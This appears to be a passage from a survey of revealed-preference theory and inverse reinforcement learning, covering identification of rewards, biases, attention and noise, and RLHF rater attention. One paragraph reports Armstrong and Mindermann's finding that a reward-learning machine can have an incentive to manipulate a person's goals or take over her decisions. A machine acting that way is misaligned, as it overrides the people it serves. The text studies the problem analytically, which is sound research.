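Shopper B, whose two purchases failed Afriat's test, fits Armstrong and Mindermann's framework if each combination of prices and budget is a state, each bundle is an action, and the shop offers a finite list of bundles. One pair compatible with his purchases combines the utility function √x + √y with a planner that swaps the price tags, which represents his possible mix-up. Many other pairs also explain his purchases, and each conflicts with something that Afriat assumes.

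| Explanation of Shopper B's purchases | Assumption of Afriat's that it violates |
|---|---|
| Every bundle has a utility of zero, so he may buy anything | Utility is increasing |
| He maximizes a utility function that changes with the budget | The same utility function applies to every budget |
| He wants the opposite of what he seems to want and picks the worst bundle | He maximizes |
| He has some increasing utility function and ignores it | He maximizes |
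| He maximizes √x + √y but swaps the price tags | He maximizes at the true prices |

Assuming that utility is increasing rules out the reward of zero, but it still allows a version of the reward that encodes the policy. Suppose B maximizes x^(1/9) · y^(8/9) on the first trip and x^(8/9) · y^(1/9) on the second. Both functions increase in both foods, and with 9 to spend they lead to exactly the bundles he bought. By changing the function from trip to trip, an observer could explain any purchases that use up the budget. Afriat's theorem can rule out some sets of purchases only because the utility function has to stay the same when the budget changes.

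Assuming that a person maximizes utility rules out the sign flip. For shopping, assuming that utility increases with quantity also rules it out, because if more food is better under one utility function, it is worse under the negative of that function. This second assumption doesn't help with Maria's choice between cake and fruit, since neither option is more of the other. An observer then has only the assumption about her planner to tell her preference from its opposite.

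These assumptions exclude sensible explanations along with absurd ones. B may have mixed up the price tags, but Afriat's theorem rules out that explanation just as it rules out a shopper who wants nothing. If an economist relaxes the assumption of maximization enough to allow every possible mistake, he also allows the indifferent planner and the sign flip. He needs a basis for allowing some mistakes and not others, which B's purchases don't provide.

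### Economists with the same problem

In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin reach a similar impossibility result without allowing any irrationality. They assume that people always choose what makes them happiest, but they allow happiness with an option to depend on the menu from which it was chosen. They prove that for any record of choices, and any menu in it, some happiness function fits all the choices and makes that menu the best one to face.

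When a person chooses from a menu, she compares only the options on it, so her choice gives no information about how one menu compares with another. If we add the same large number to the happiness she gets from every option on one menu, she still chooses the same option, but that menu now makes her happier than any other.

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with an extreme case. A woman always chooses cake over a painful death. Her choices are consistent with her being happiest when death is her only option, as long as she prefers cake whenever she has the choice. Asking her to choose between the menu "death" and the menu "cake or death" doesn't rule this out, because cake is still available to her while she answers.

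Nobody believes this about death and cake, but the doubt is serious in other cases. Someone who always shares her money when she can may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid guilt and wish she had never had the opportunity. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. Some of them may still be unhappy to get less than the stranger and accept it only because they would feel worse about hurting the stranger. Kőszegi and Rabin think the standard assumptions are reasonable enough for most economic questions, but they object to the belief that choices alone support the conclusions.

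The same freedom lets a theorist explain away any mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) show this with coin tosses in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. After three heads in a row, a woman turns down a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and takes one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails, although it pays less on average. After three tails she does the reverse. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that the other side is "due". But a theorist could suppose that she likes betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails, in which case she makes no mistake.

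Kőszegi and Rabin choose between these explanations by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever side comes up. Her bets then reveal her mistaken beliefs, which help reveal her other preferences. Suppose that after three heads she would rather get 4 apples if the coin lands heads and 4 oranges if it lands tails than 5 oranges if it lands heads and 5 apples if it lands tails. Because she thinks tails is more likely, she must like oranges more than apples. An economist who insisted that she makes no mistakes could not draw this conclusion. The assumption about money is very plausible, but her bets can't confirm it.

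Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may not be clear which one. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics and would commit herself to it now, but asks for them during labor. She may have underestimated the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or she may lack the self-control to do what she really wants, in which case her earlier choice is better. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other situations in which these two explanations predict different behavior, as economists do with any rival theories.

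### How people read one another

Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behavior fits every goal, so observation alone can't reveal what someone wants. They argue that this applies to human observers too. Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. If people can do this successfully, they must already share normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

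They illustrate one possible source of such assumptions with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may have called because she wants the money and worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he would. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

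An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell the two versions apart. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the observer knows that a quantity in her brain represents her chance of winning, and quantities in the brain aren't labeled. Commenting on a later post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would consider even a perfect model of the brain insufficient without a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

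Without such assumptions, a machine also can't determine whether it has helped someone or manipulated her. Suppose an advertisement changes what Maria buys. She may still be acting rationally and now want the new product, or she may want what she always wanted and the advertisement has overridden her judgment. Both accounts fit everything she does before and after seeing the advertisement.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can give a machine an incentive to manipulate people, even if it assigns the first account a very low probability. The machine can choose her new goal. If it finds one that is very easy to satisfy, and pursuing it does little damage to her original goal, changing her can yield a higher expected reward than leaving her alone. If she was not fully rational to begin with, the machine can gain just by taking over her decisions and pursuing her original goal more efficiently.

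### Whether there is a true preference to find

The regret bound compares a machine's policy with the best policy for the person's true reward function. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have such a function. They criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. They argue that this method, *preference purification*, models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In their view, it attributes every bias to the shell and assumes that the inner agent is rational without explaining that agent's psychology.

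One of their examples is an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. The experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked others to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. It is hard to see a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and Infante and colleagues see no obvious way even to define the correct answer.

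Infante and colleagues find the same difficulty in an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate presenting options so that people choose better. A cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whatever she displays most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein say that such customers lack well-formed preferences, but in later work they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues ask how a planner is supposed to reconstruct these judgments. If Maria takes whatever is by the till, she may have no further preference between cake and fruit for the planner to discover.

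Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem holds whether or not Maria has an inner preference, since it only concerns which pairs of planner and reward fit her behavior. But their hope of inferring the rest from a few normative assumptions depends on whether she has one. If she doesn't, those assumptions partly decide what will count as her preference, and more data could not show them to be right or wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's own evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, and even within one person, also suggests that the assumptions play this role.

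Infante and colleagues still accept that some choices are mistakes. Some energy companies sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake because the prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's psychology. They see no obvious equivalent for ranking a mug against money, or an apple against a Mars bar.

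## Partly restricted planners: noise, present bias and limited attention

Economists who study mistakes rarely allow every possible planner. They usually start from a person who does what is best for her and add one imperfection, such as random error or a tendency to put things off or overlook options. Whether such a model keeps most of the power of Afriat's test depends on how freely the observer may choose the parts of the model he can't see, such as the distribution of the errors.

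### Noise of any shape

People who play games for money in a laboratory often depart from *Nash equilibrium*, in which everyone's action is a best reply to what the others do. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed *quantal response equilibrium*, which adds noise. Each player correctly anticipates how often the others take each action, so she knows what each of her actions pays on average. She adds a random number with an average of zero to each of these payoffs and takes the action with the highest total. As with logit choice, the random numbers can represent mistakes or reasons that the observer can't see.

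Quantal response equilibrium fits behavior in auctions, bargaining and many other experiments, often far better than Nash equilibrium does. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if the observer may choose the distribution of the noise, the model can fit any behavior in any single game, as long as each player takes every action at least occasionally. This remains true if the noise must be independent across actions, or if it must have the same distribution for every action but can be dependent across actions.

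The proof takes the players one at a time. Once the observer knows how the others behave, a player's average payoffs are fixed numbers, and she faces an ordinary choice like Maria's. Suppose cake is worth 2 to Maria on average and fruit is worth 1, but she takes fruit on 90 percent of days. Her choices fit these values if fruit is worth 1 every day, and cake is worth 20 on one day in ten and nothing on the other nine. Cake is still worth 2 on average, but fruit is better on nine days out of ten. This works because the model restricts only the average of the noise, while Maria's choices depend on how often cake is worth more than fruit, not on how much more.

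If the noise on both foods must have the same distribution, the observer can spread the noise on fruit evenly between −10 and 10. He then sets the noise on cake 2 lower than the noise on fruit, or 18 higher when 2 lower would fall below −10. The noise on cake is then also spread evenly between −10 and 10, but on nine days out of ten it is 2 lower than the noise on fruit, which outweighs cake's advantage of 1.

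The observer loses this freedom if the noise has to be independent and identically distributed. Maria would then have to take the more valuable food on at least half of all days, and 90 percent fruit would refute the model. Logit choice assumes noise of this kind with one particular shape, so it is usually more restrictive, though how much more depends on the game. Haile and colleagues discuss a game in which each player has three actions, one of them so unattractive that players with logit noise almost never take it. Logit noise can then fit practically any split between the other two, as long as players take the better one at least as often as the worse one.

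In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the theorem matters mainly for testing. Someone who wants to learn what people want has to infer the payoffs as well. Haile and colleagues point out that behavior in a single game then contains no information about payoffs, because every set of payoffs fits every pattern of behavior. If Maria chooses fruit 90 percent of the time, her choices fit an average value of 2 for cake and 1 for fruit, and they fit the reverse equally well.

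Steven Berry proved in 1994 that if the distribution of the noise is fixed instead, exactly one set of average values fits a person's choice frequencies, apart from a constant added to all of them. Logit choice fixes the noise in this way, so it gave a precise difference in value for any mix of cake and fruit days, and no mix could have shown it to be wrong.

Economists can make the model testable again by comparing several games and assuming that the noise stays the same when the payoffs change. Players should then never take an action less often when its average payoff rises and the others stay the same. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) build similar conditions into the definition. In their version, players take better actions more often, and they take an action more often when its payoff rises. Stable noise is a substantive assumption. According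 to Haile and colleagues, most studies estimate the noise separately for each version of a game, and Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had rejected a fixed distribution in an earlier study of auctions.

### Putting things off

Someone with *present bias* gives extra weight to what happens now. Economists usually model this by multiplying the value of everything that happens later by a factor b between 0 and 1, in addition to the ordinary discount factor β. A person with b = 1 has no present bias. A person with b = 0.5 and β = 1 treats a loss of 10 tomorrow like a loss of 5 today.

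A person may finish a task just before the deadline because of present bias, or because she was waiting for a less busy day. Some economists have used such timing as a sign of present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask whether an observer can tell these reasons apart. (They write β for the factor called b here, and δ for the ordinary discount factor.) In their model, a person has a fixed number of days to complete a task and usually incurs a penalty if she doesn't. Each day she learns how great a burden the task would be that day and decides whether to do it. The burdens on different days are independent draws from one distribution, which she knows and the observer doesn't. The observer knows exactly how likely she is to do the task on each day if she hasn't done it yet.

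Some records contradict this model. Heidhues and Strack prove that if someone hasn't done the task yet, their chance of doing it on a given day can never fall as the deadline approaches. With fewer days left, there are fewer chances of a day when the task is easy, so waiting becomes less attractive. If a person's chance is 50 percent on Monday and 30 percent on Tuesday, no degree of present bias can explain it. The test applies to individuals, because a group can fail it even if every member passes. If some people do the task at once and everyone else waits until the last day, the group's rate drops to zero in between.

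However, the observer can't tell from the record how present-biased the person is. Heidhues and Strack prove that any record that passes the test fits any degree of present bias if the observer may choose the distribution of costs. Their proofs cover people who foresee their own present bias fully or not at all, but not people who foresee it partly.

Suppose Clara and David each have two days to file a form and will pay a fine of 10 afterwards if they don't. Clara has no present bias, David has b = 0.5, and β is 1 for both.

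| | Clara (b = 1) | David (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on an easy day (probability 1/2) | 2 | 1 |
| Cost on a medium day (probability 1/4) | 8 | 3 |
| Cost on a hard day (probability 1/4) | 12 | 12 |
| Expected cost of waiting on the first day | 5.5 | 3.75 |
| Highest cost accepted on the first day | 5.5 | about 1.9 |
| Highest cost accepted on the second day | 10 | 5 |

The expected cost of waiting includes the fine, which both of them would rather pay than file on a hard day. Both file on the first day only if it is easy, which has a 50 percent chance, and on the second day if it is easy or medium, which has a 75 percent chance. Their records are the same, but on a medium first day Clara is right to wait, while David is procrastinating, because filing would cost him 3 and waiting costs him 3.75 on average.

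The observer sees how often the cost falls below the person's limit, but not the cost or the limit itself, so he can explain the same behavior with a stronger present bias and lower costs. For a person who foresees her bias, Heidhues and Strack extend this result to any number of days by placing one possible payoff exactly at each day's limit and solving a system of linear equations for the payoffs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, present bias belongs to the planner and the costs belong to the reward. The two can offset each other even though the observer has restricted the planners to a family with very few unknown parameters.

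In practice, economists estimate present bias by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution. Heidhues and Strack show how much the assumed shape matters by simulating a person who has five days to do a task and no present bias. Her payoffs from doing the task follow a uniform distribution, so all values within a range are equally likely. The analyst knows the mean and standard deviation of her payoffs, her exact completion rates and her ordinary discount factor, but assumes the wrong shape. If he assumes a normal distribution, he estimates b at about 0.82. He gets about 0.76 with a logistic distribution, which underlies logit choice between two options, and about 0.56 with an extreme value distribution. The normal distribution fits the completion rates so closely that he would see no sign of the error.

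A longer record doesn't necessarily improve the estimates. In a variant where the person has a present bias of b = 0.9, the estimates eventually move further from the truth as the number of days grows. Different data can help more. Heidhues and Strack suggest also asking people at the end of each day what continuing with the task is worth to them. For a tax return, this means asking what they would pay to have someone else file it immediately. In the simulated case, five days of such answers still leave every b between 0.82 and 1.28 possible, even for an analyst who knows that β is 1. Twenty days of answers narrow b to a small range.

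Even the testable part of the model depends on the assumption that every day's cost comes from the same distribution. Without that assumption, the observer can explain any record by supposing that the task costs nothing with a probability equal to that day's completion rate and costs 1 otherwise.

### Overlooked options

Revealed preference theory normally assumes that people consider every available option. But someone shopping online may look only at the first page of results and buy the best item there, even though she would have preferred one on the second page. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) study a person with a stable ranking who chooses the best option she notices. If the observer may assume anything about what she notices, any ranking is consistent with any choice, because she may have noticed only the option she chose.

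They therefore add the restriction that removing an option the person doesn't notice doesn't change which other options she notices. They call a rule of attention with this property an *attention filter*. Someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers has one, since removing a more expensive supplier doesn't change which three she considers. So does someone who weighs the effort of inspecting each option against the likely benefit.

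Suppose the canteen adds yogurt, and Maria makes these choices:

| On offer | Maria takes |
|---|---|
| Cake, fruit, yogurt | Cake |
| Cake, fruit | Cake |
| Fruit, yogurt | Fruit |
| Cake, yogurt | Yogurt |

No single ranking explains this if she notices everything, because her choices between pairs form a loop. When the canteen removes the fruit from the full menu, she switches from cake to yogurt. If she had overlooked the fruit, she would have noticed the same options without it and would still have taken cake. So she must have noticed the fruit, and since she took cake anyway, she likes cake better than fruit. In general, Masatlioglu and colleagues conclude that whenever removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the person prefers what she originally chose to what was removed.

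Her choice of yogurt over cake does not support a similar inference. Perhaps the fruit bowl usually draws her eye to the counter where the cake stands, and without it she looks only in the fridge, where she finds the yogurt. Cake could then be her favorite even though she chooses the yogurt.

The model can be tested only with four or more options. With three, the observer can explain any choices Maria makes by supposing that her favorite is the item she takes from the full menu, that she notices everything on that menu, and that she notices only what she takes from each pair. Her choices can contradict the model once there is a fourth option. Suppose that she also takes fruit when the canteen offers cake, fruit and soup, but takes soup once the cake is gone. By the same argument, she likes fruit better than cake. The observer has already inferred the opposite from her earlier choices, so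 no ranking of the options is consistent with both the model and everything she chose.

The inference also requires that a person change her choice when an unchosen option is removed, and many people never do. If Maria always chose in line with one ranking, this would never happen, and the model would reveal nothing about her preferences, because she might have overlooked everything she didn't take. Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2015), in *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention*, discuss ways to fill such gaps. One is to take a person's choices at face value wherever this doesn't contradict the preferences already revealed by her changes of choice. This gives a usable ranking but adds a normative assumption.

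The conclusions also depend on the rule of attention. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) analyze the table's pattern of choices, with letters instead of snacks, under a different rule. They assume that a person who notices an option on a menu also notices it on any smaller menu that includes it. Maria takes the cake from the full menu, so she must notice it there. She must then also notice it when only cake and yogurt are on offer, and since she takes the yogurt, she likes yogurt better than cake. This rule does not determine whether she prefers cake to fruit, which was the one comparison the attention filter determined.

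Akgün and Gerasimou give one explanation under the attention filter in which cake is Maria's favorite of the three, and another under the crowded-shelf rule in which it is her least favorite. Her four choices don't favor either rule, and the crowded-shelf rule is as plausible as the attention filter in a canteen, where a large cake may hide the fruit behind it.

### Testable and identified

The table places the three results between Afriat's theorem and Armstrong and Mindermann's. The last column shows whether the observer can learn the degree of present bias, in Heidhues and Strack's case, or the person's preferences or payoffs, in the others.

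| Result | What the observer assumes | What he may choose freely | Testable? | Identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | The shopper buys the best affordable basket | Any increasing utility function | Yes | Partially: the data rank some bundles |
| Masatlioglu and colleagues | She takes the best option she notices, and has an attention filter | Her ranking, and which attention filter she has | Yes, with four or more options | Partially: only where removing an option changes the choice |
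| Heidhues and Strack | She weighs acting now against waiting, with costs from one distribution | The distribution of costs and the degree of present bias | Yes: completion rates can't fall | No: any degree of present bias fits |
| Haile and colleagues | She takes the action with the highest payoff plus noise | The payoffs and the distribution of the noise | Not in a single game | No |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Nothing about the planner | The planner and the reward | No | No |

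Limiting the model to a short list of planners isn't enough to identify a preference or a bias. The observer also has to rule out different combinations of the model's unobserved parts that would produce the same behavior. For example, a change in assumed costs can offset a change in present bias, and a change in noise can offset a change in payoff differences. Masatlioglu and colleagues can identify part of the ranking because, when removing an unchosen option changes the choice, an attention filter can't explain why that option wasn't chosen.

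The choice between models that fit equally well can have large consequences. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) compares two accounts of how people decide whether to buy a good. In the standard account, people notice the good at every price but value it differently. In Patel's, everyone has the same preferences, but each person ignores goods above a personal price limit. Patel proves that this second account fits any data the standard account fits, if income doesn't affect how much people will pay.

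Suppose 60 percent of people buy an umbrella at a price of 4 and 40 percent at 6, and sales reach zero only at 10. In the standard account, the people who stop buying when the price rises from 4 to 6 valued the umbrella at between 4 and 6, so each of them loses at most 2. In Patel's account, they value it at 10 like everyone else but have stopped considering it. Each of them loses 6, because they go without something worth 10 that used to cost them 4. A government estimating how much an umbrella tax hurts people would get very different answers from the same sales figures, depending on which account it used.

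A good fit also does not show that limited attention caused the choices. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, show that many other models of choice are equivalent to special cases of choice with an attention filter. Someone who follows one of those other procedures would therefore pass the test for limited attention even if she noticed every option.

### Fitting the models to real choices

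Akgün and Gerasimou measured how much such models reveal about real people, using two online experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose among four knitted dresses, once from each of the 11 possible menus of two or more. In the other, 336 people chose among five ponchos, from 16 of the 26 possible menus. Participants received a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn. In the dress experiment, 70 percent of people made every choice in line with a single personal ranking, as did 50 percent in the poncho experiment.

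That left 82 people in the first experiment and 167 in the second. Akgün and Gerasimou tried to explain their choices with the attention filter, the crowded-shelf rule and *shortlisting*, in which a person first eliminates options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another. They also generated 10,000 random records for each experiment to see how easily each model fits choices not based on preferences.

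| Model | Dresses: people fitted | Dresses: random records fitted | Ponchos: people fitted | Ponchos: random records fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention filter | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowded-shelf rule | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Shortlisting | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The attention filter's perfect score for ponchos is no evidence for the model, because the model also fits every random record. Akgün and Gerasimou attribute this partly to the lack of three-poncho menus, which gives the observer more freedom in deciding what people noticed. Shortlisting fits few people's choices, but it almost never fits random ones, so its successes are more informative.

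The models also allow many explanations of the same person's choices. In the dress experiment, among people whose choices could be explained by an attention filter, an average of 1,932 combinations of a ranking and a filter fitted each person's choices. For one person in the poncho experiment, the number was nearly 351,000. Akgün and Gerasimou then discarded every combination for which another fitting combination had the same ranking and more attention. This reduced the average to 8 for dresses and 79 for ponchos.

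They compared this with treating the same people as ordinary maximizers who sometimes make mistakes. For each person, they looked for the rankings that required the fewest mistakes. There were about 1.5 such rankings on average, and usually only one. The number of mistakes was almost always one or two. They also tested whether each fit was better than a random chooser could plausibly have achieved. Between 68 and 80 percent of these approximate fits passed, but none of the perfect fits from the two attention models did.

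The contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks. Several of the 8 or 79 combinations may share a ranking and differ only in what the person noticed, so there may be fewer possible rankings than combinations. The ordinary model also gives a clear answer partly because it makes the normative assumption that people make as few mistakes as possible. If a person consistently overlooked her favorite dress, the model would count the few times she noticed and took it as mistakes.

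Akgün and Gerasimou don't claim to know whether these people made mistakes or overlooked options, but their results are a good reason not to choose a model by its fit alone.

### Learning from the wrong menu

Machines that learn rewards from people face the same problem when they have to assume which options a person was choosing from. AI researchers call a wrong assumption here *choice-set misspecification*. This error is hard to avoid when learning from demonstrations, because the machine has to compare what the person did with everything else she could have done, and nobody knows which alternatives she considered.

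Suppose Maria follows logit choice as before, so that she takes cake 73 percent of the time when she notices both foods. But the cake stands in a corner and she notices it on only one day in five, so she takes it on about 15 percent of all days. A program that assumes she always notices both will infer from the log odds that cake is worth about 1.8 less to her than fruit, when it is worth 1 more. The program gets the order wrong whenever she notices the cake on fewer than about 68 percent of days, and more observations would only increase its confidence in the wrong order.

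Such an error can spread to other situations, because reward functions often score features that many options share. Suppose a driver takes the main road because he has never heard of a shortcut through narrow streets. A program that assumes he knows every road may infer that he dislikes narrow streets, and then route him away from such streets in a city he has never visited.

A program can also leave out an option that the person did consider. Under logit choice, comparisons between the remaining options stay accurate, because the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Real choices often violate this rule when options resemble one another. Suppose Maria takes chocolate cake on 30 percent of days, carrot cake on 30 percent and fruit on 40 percent, and would switch to the other cake if one ran out. A program that omits carrot cake and drops the days she takes it will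 infer that she prefers fruit to chocolate cake, because she takes fruit more often. But if the canteen offered only chocolate cake and fruit, she would take the cake on 60 percent of days.

In RLHF, the developer knows which two answers were on the rater's screen, but may not know whether she considered both. The inference that Masatlioglu and colleagues propose needs at least three answers, because if there are only two and the developer removes the one she rejected, her choice can't change. With three, the developer could remove one that she rejected and ask again. If she then picked a different answer, and if she has an attention filter, she must have considered the removed answer and liked it less than her first pick. Even then, the developer would learn only whether she considered an answer at all, so a rater who glances at every answer but skips the paragraph with the error in it would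 look fully attentive.

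## Watching the same person in changed environments

Economists and AI researchers who study repeated choices usually fix the planner by assuming logit choice, which leaves only the reward unknown. Many rewards still fit the same behavior, and they can lead to opposite predictions about what the person will do in new circumstances. An observer can often tell these rewards apart by watching her after her circumstances change, provided he is right about how she chooses.

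### One model with two origins

In 1987 John Rust extended logit choice from single decisions to sequences of them. As Rawat and Rust describe the model, a person in state s gets a private bonus or cost for each action, which the observer can't see. She adds it to the action's value, Q(s, a), and takes the action with the highest total. If the private terms follow an extreme value distribution with spread σ and are independent from one occasion to the next, two equations describe her:

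Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × expected V of the state that follows

V(s) = σ × log(sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a) / σ))

V(s) is the average value she can expect from state s before she learns that day's private terms. She takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / σ). Rawat and Rust call both assumptions about the private terms restrictive and explain that economists make them largely to keep the calculations manageable.

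IRL researchers reached the same equations through *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. In *maximum-entropy IRL*, a person receives her ordinary reward plus a bonus of σ times the entropy of her choice. Suppose cake is worth 2 to Maria, fruit is worth 1, and σ is 1. If she always takes cake, she gets 2 and no bonus. If she tosses a coin, she gets 1.5 on average plus a bonus of 0.69, for a total of 2.19. She does best by taking cake 73 percent of the time, for a total of 2.31. The 73 percent is the logit probability, and 2.31 is also V for Maria's choice.

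Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves in general that a person with private terms and a person who values unpredictability have the same policy if they share a reward and discount factor, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who introduced the method to IRL, looked for policies that collect the same average amount of each chosen feature as the demonstrator, and chose the most random of these because it assumes the least beyond the data. They did not need to believe that people enjoy being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust show that this method gives the same answer as fitting the economists' model by maximum likelihood.

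### Three accounts of one habit

The logit formula lets an observer work backwards from behavior to values, but only part of the way. For any two actions a and b in the same state,

log(probability of a / probability of b) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / σ

From the probabilities, the observer can therefore infer how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is or how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward rather than from what follows. With n actions, the observer learns n − 1 differences in value per state and has to infer n rewards from them.

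This missing number is called a *potential*. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

new reward = r(s, a) + β × expected Φ of the state that follows − Φ(s)

The change adds reward when the person moves to a state with a high potential and takes it back when she acts there. Every action in state s loses the same amount of value, Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay the same, and so does her behavior. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that if two rewards produce the same logit policy with the same transitions and discount factor, they can differ only by a potential term.

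Suppose Nadia cycles to work. Every Sunday she either services her bike, and it runs well the next week, or leaves it, and it runs badly. Her discount factor is 0.8 per week and σ is 1. She services the bike on 73 percent of Sundays, whether it ran well or badly that week. The log odds are 1, so servicing is worth 1 more to her than leaving the bike alone. The table gives three rewards that explain this behavior.

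| | Servicing is a chore | Servicing is neutral | Servicing is fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a week on a bad bike | −5 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Reward for servicing | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage of servicing | 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1 | 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 | 1 |
| Sundays with a service | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| If a mechanic services every bike | 5% | 50% | 73% |

A potential of 5 for a good bike and 0 for a bad one turns the chore account into the fun account. In a good week, the new reward is 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 for leaving the bike and −3 + 4 − 5 = −4 for servicing it. In a bad week, it is −5 + 0 − 0 = −5 for leaving it and −8 + 4 − 0 = −4 for servicing it. Adding 5 to all four rewards, which doesn't change which choice is best, gives 0 for leaving the bike and 1 for servicing it in both kinds of week.

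Now suppose Nadia's employer hires a mechanic who services every bike on Sunday night. Her bike will run well whatever she does, so only the immediate reward of servicing matters. She will almost stop if it is a chore and carry on as before if it is fun. The employer can't tell from her past Sundays which will happen, even if he has watched her for years.

Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the person's own choice probabilities always fits as a reward. For Nadia this gives −0.31 for servicing the bike and −1.31 for leaving it, which are the fun account's rewards minus a constant. Every state then has a value of zero, so she has no reason to look ahead. This reward resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, in which Maria wants to do exactly what she does, but here it fits even though the observer has fixed the planner.

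### Questions that all the accounts answer alike

Some predictions can be made without the missing number. If the employer paid Nadia an amount worth 1 to her for each service, the advantage of servicing would rise from 1 to 2 under all three accounts, and she would service the bike on 88 percent of Sundays. In general, if a reform adds a known amount to some rewards and doesn't change the transitions, every reward function that fits the old behavior predicts the same new behavior.

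Their predictions can differ even for a reform that leaves the transitions alone, if it multiplies a reward. Suppose a new bike needs twice as much work, which doubles whatever Nadia gains or loses from a service. She would then service the bike on 12 percent of Sundays if servicing is a chore, 73 percent if it is neutral and 88 percent if it is fun.

In 2021, Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied which of these questions economists can answer without knowing the full reward. Rawat and Rust conclude from this work, and from a 2026 paper by van der Laan and colleagues, that important classes of predictions are robust, but others are sensitive to assumptions that can't be tested with the data. An economist considering a particular reform can therefore check whether the ambiguity affects predictions about it before adding any assumptions. This is less useful for a machine that has to act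 on a learned reward in situations nobody has listed.

### Fixing the reward of one action

The classical remedy in economics is to assume the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*. Kang goes through the proof that this determines all the other rewards. The log odds give the value of each action relative to the anchor. At the anchor itself, the logit formula and the equation for Q combine into

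V(s) = reward of the anchor + β × expected V after the anchor − σ × log(probability of the anchor)

Everything on the right is known except V, and exactly one V satisfies the equation in every state. The remaining rewards then follow from the equation for Q. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller introduced the first step in 1993, and Magnac and Thesmar proved the identification result.

For Nadia, an economist might assume that leaving the bike alone has a reward of zero in every state, because she does nothing. Under that assumption, the equation gives a V of about 6.6 for both a good bike and a bad one, so the economist concludes that she doesn't mind riding a bad bike and services it for fun. If he instead assumed a reward of −5 for leaving the bike alone in a bad week, he would conclude that servicing is a chore.

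Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about behavior under the old transitions, where an anchor of zero can fit any logit policy. But Nadia's example supports Rawat and Rust. An economist who sets the anchor to zero in every state has already assumed how much Nadia minds a bad bike, and will make the wrong prediction about the mechanic if she does mind.

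Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In Kang's example, Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its reward comes from the cost of a new one. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serialized fiction one episode at a time. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, now or later, so it is reasonable to set the reward of quitting to zero. This anchor let Lee and colleagues separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they look forward to the next ones. They then predicted that charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving weaker ones free would keep people reading and raise revenue.

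### Restricting what the reward can depend on

Machine learning researchers more often restrict the form of the reward. In adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, a program learns a reward and a potential separately. The potential is meant to absorb whatever is specific to the environment of the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. An ant trained by an earlier imitation method failed completely, but an ant with the reward from adversarial IRL learned a new crawling gait.

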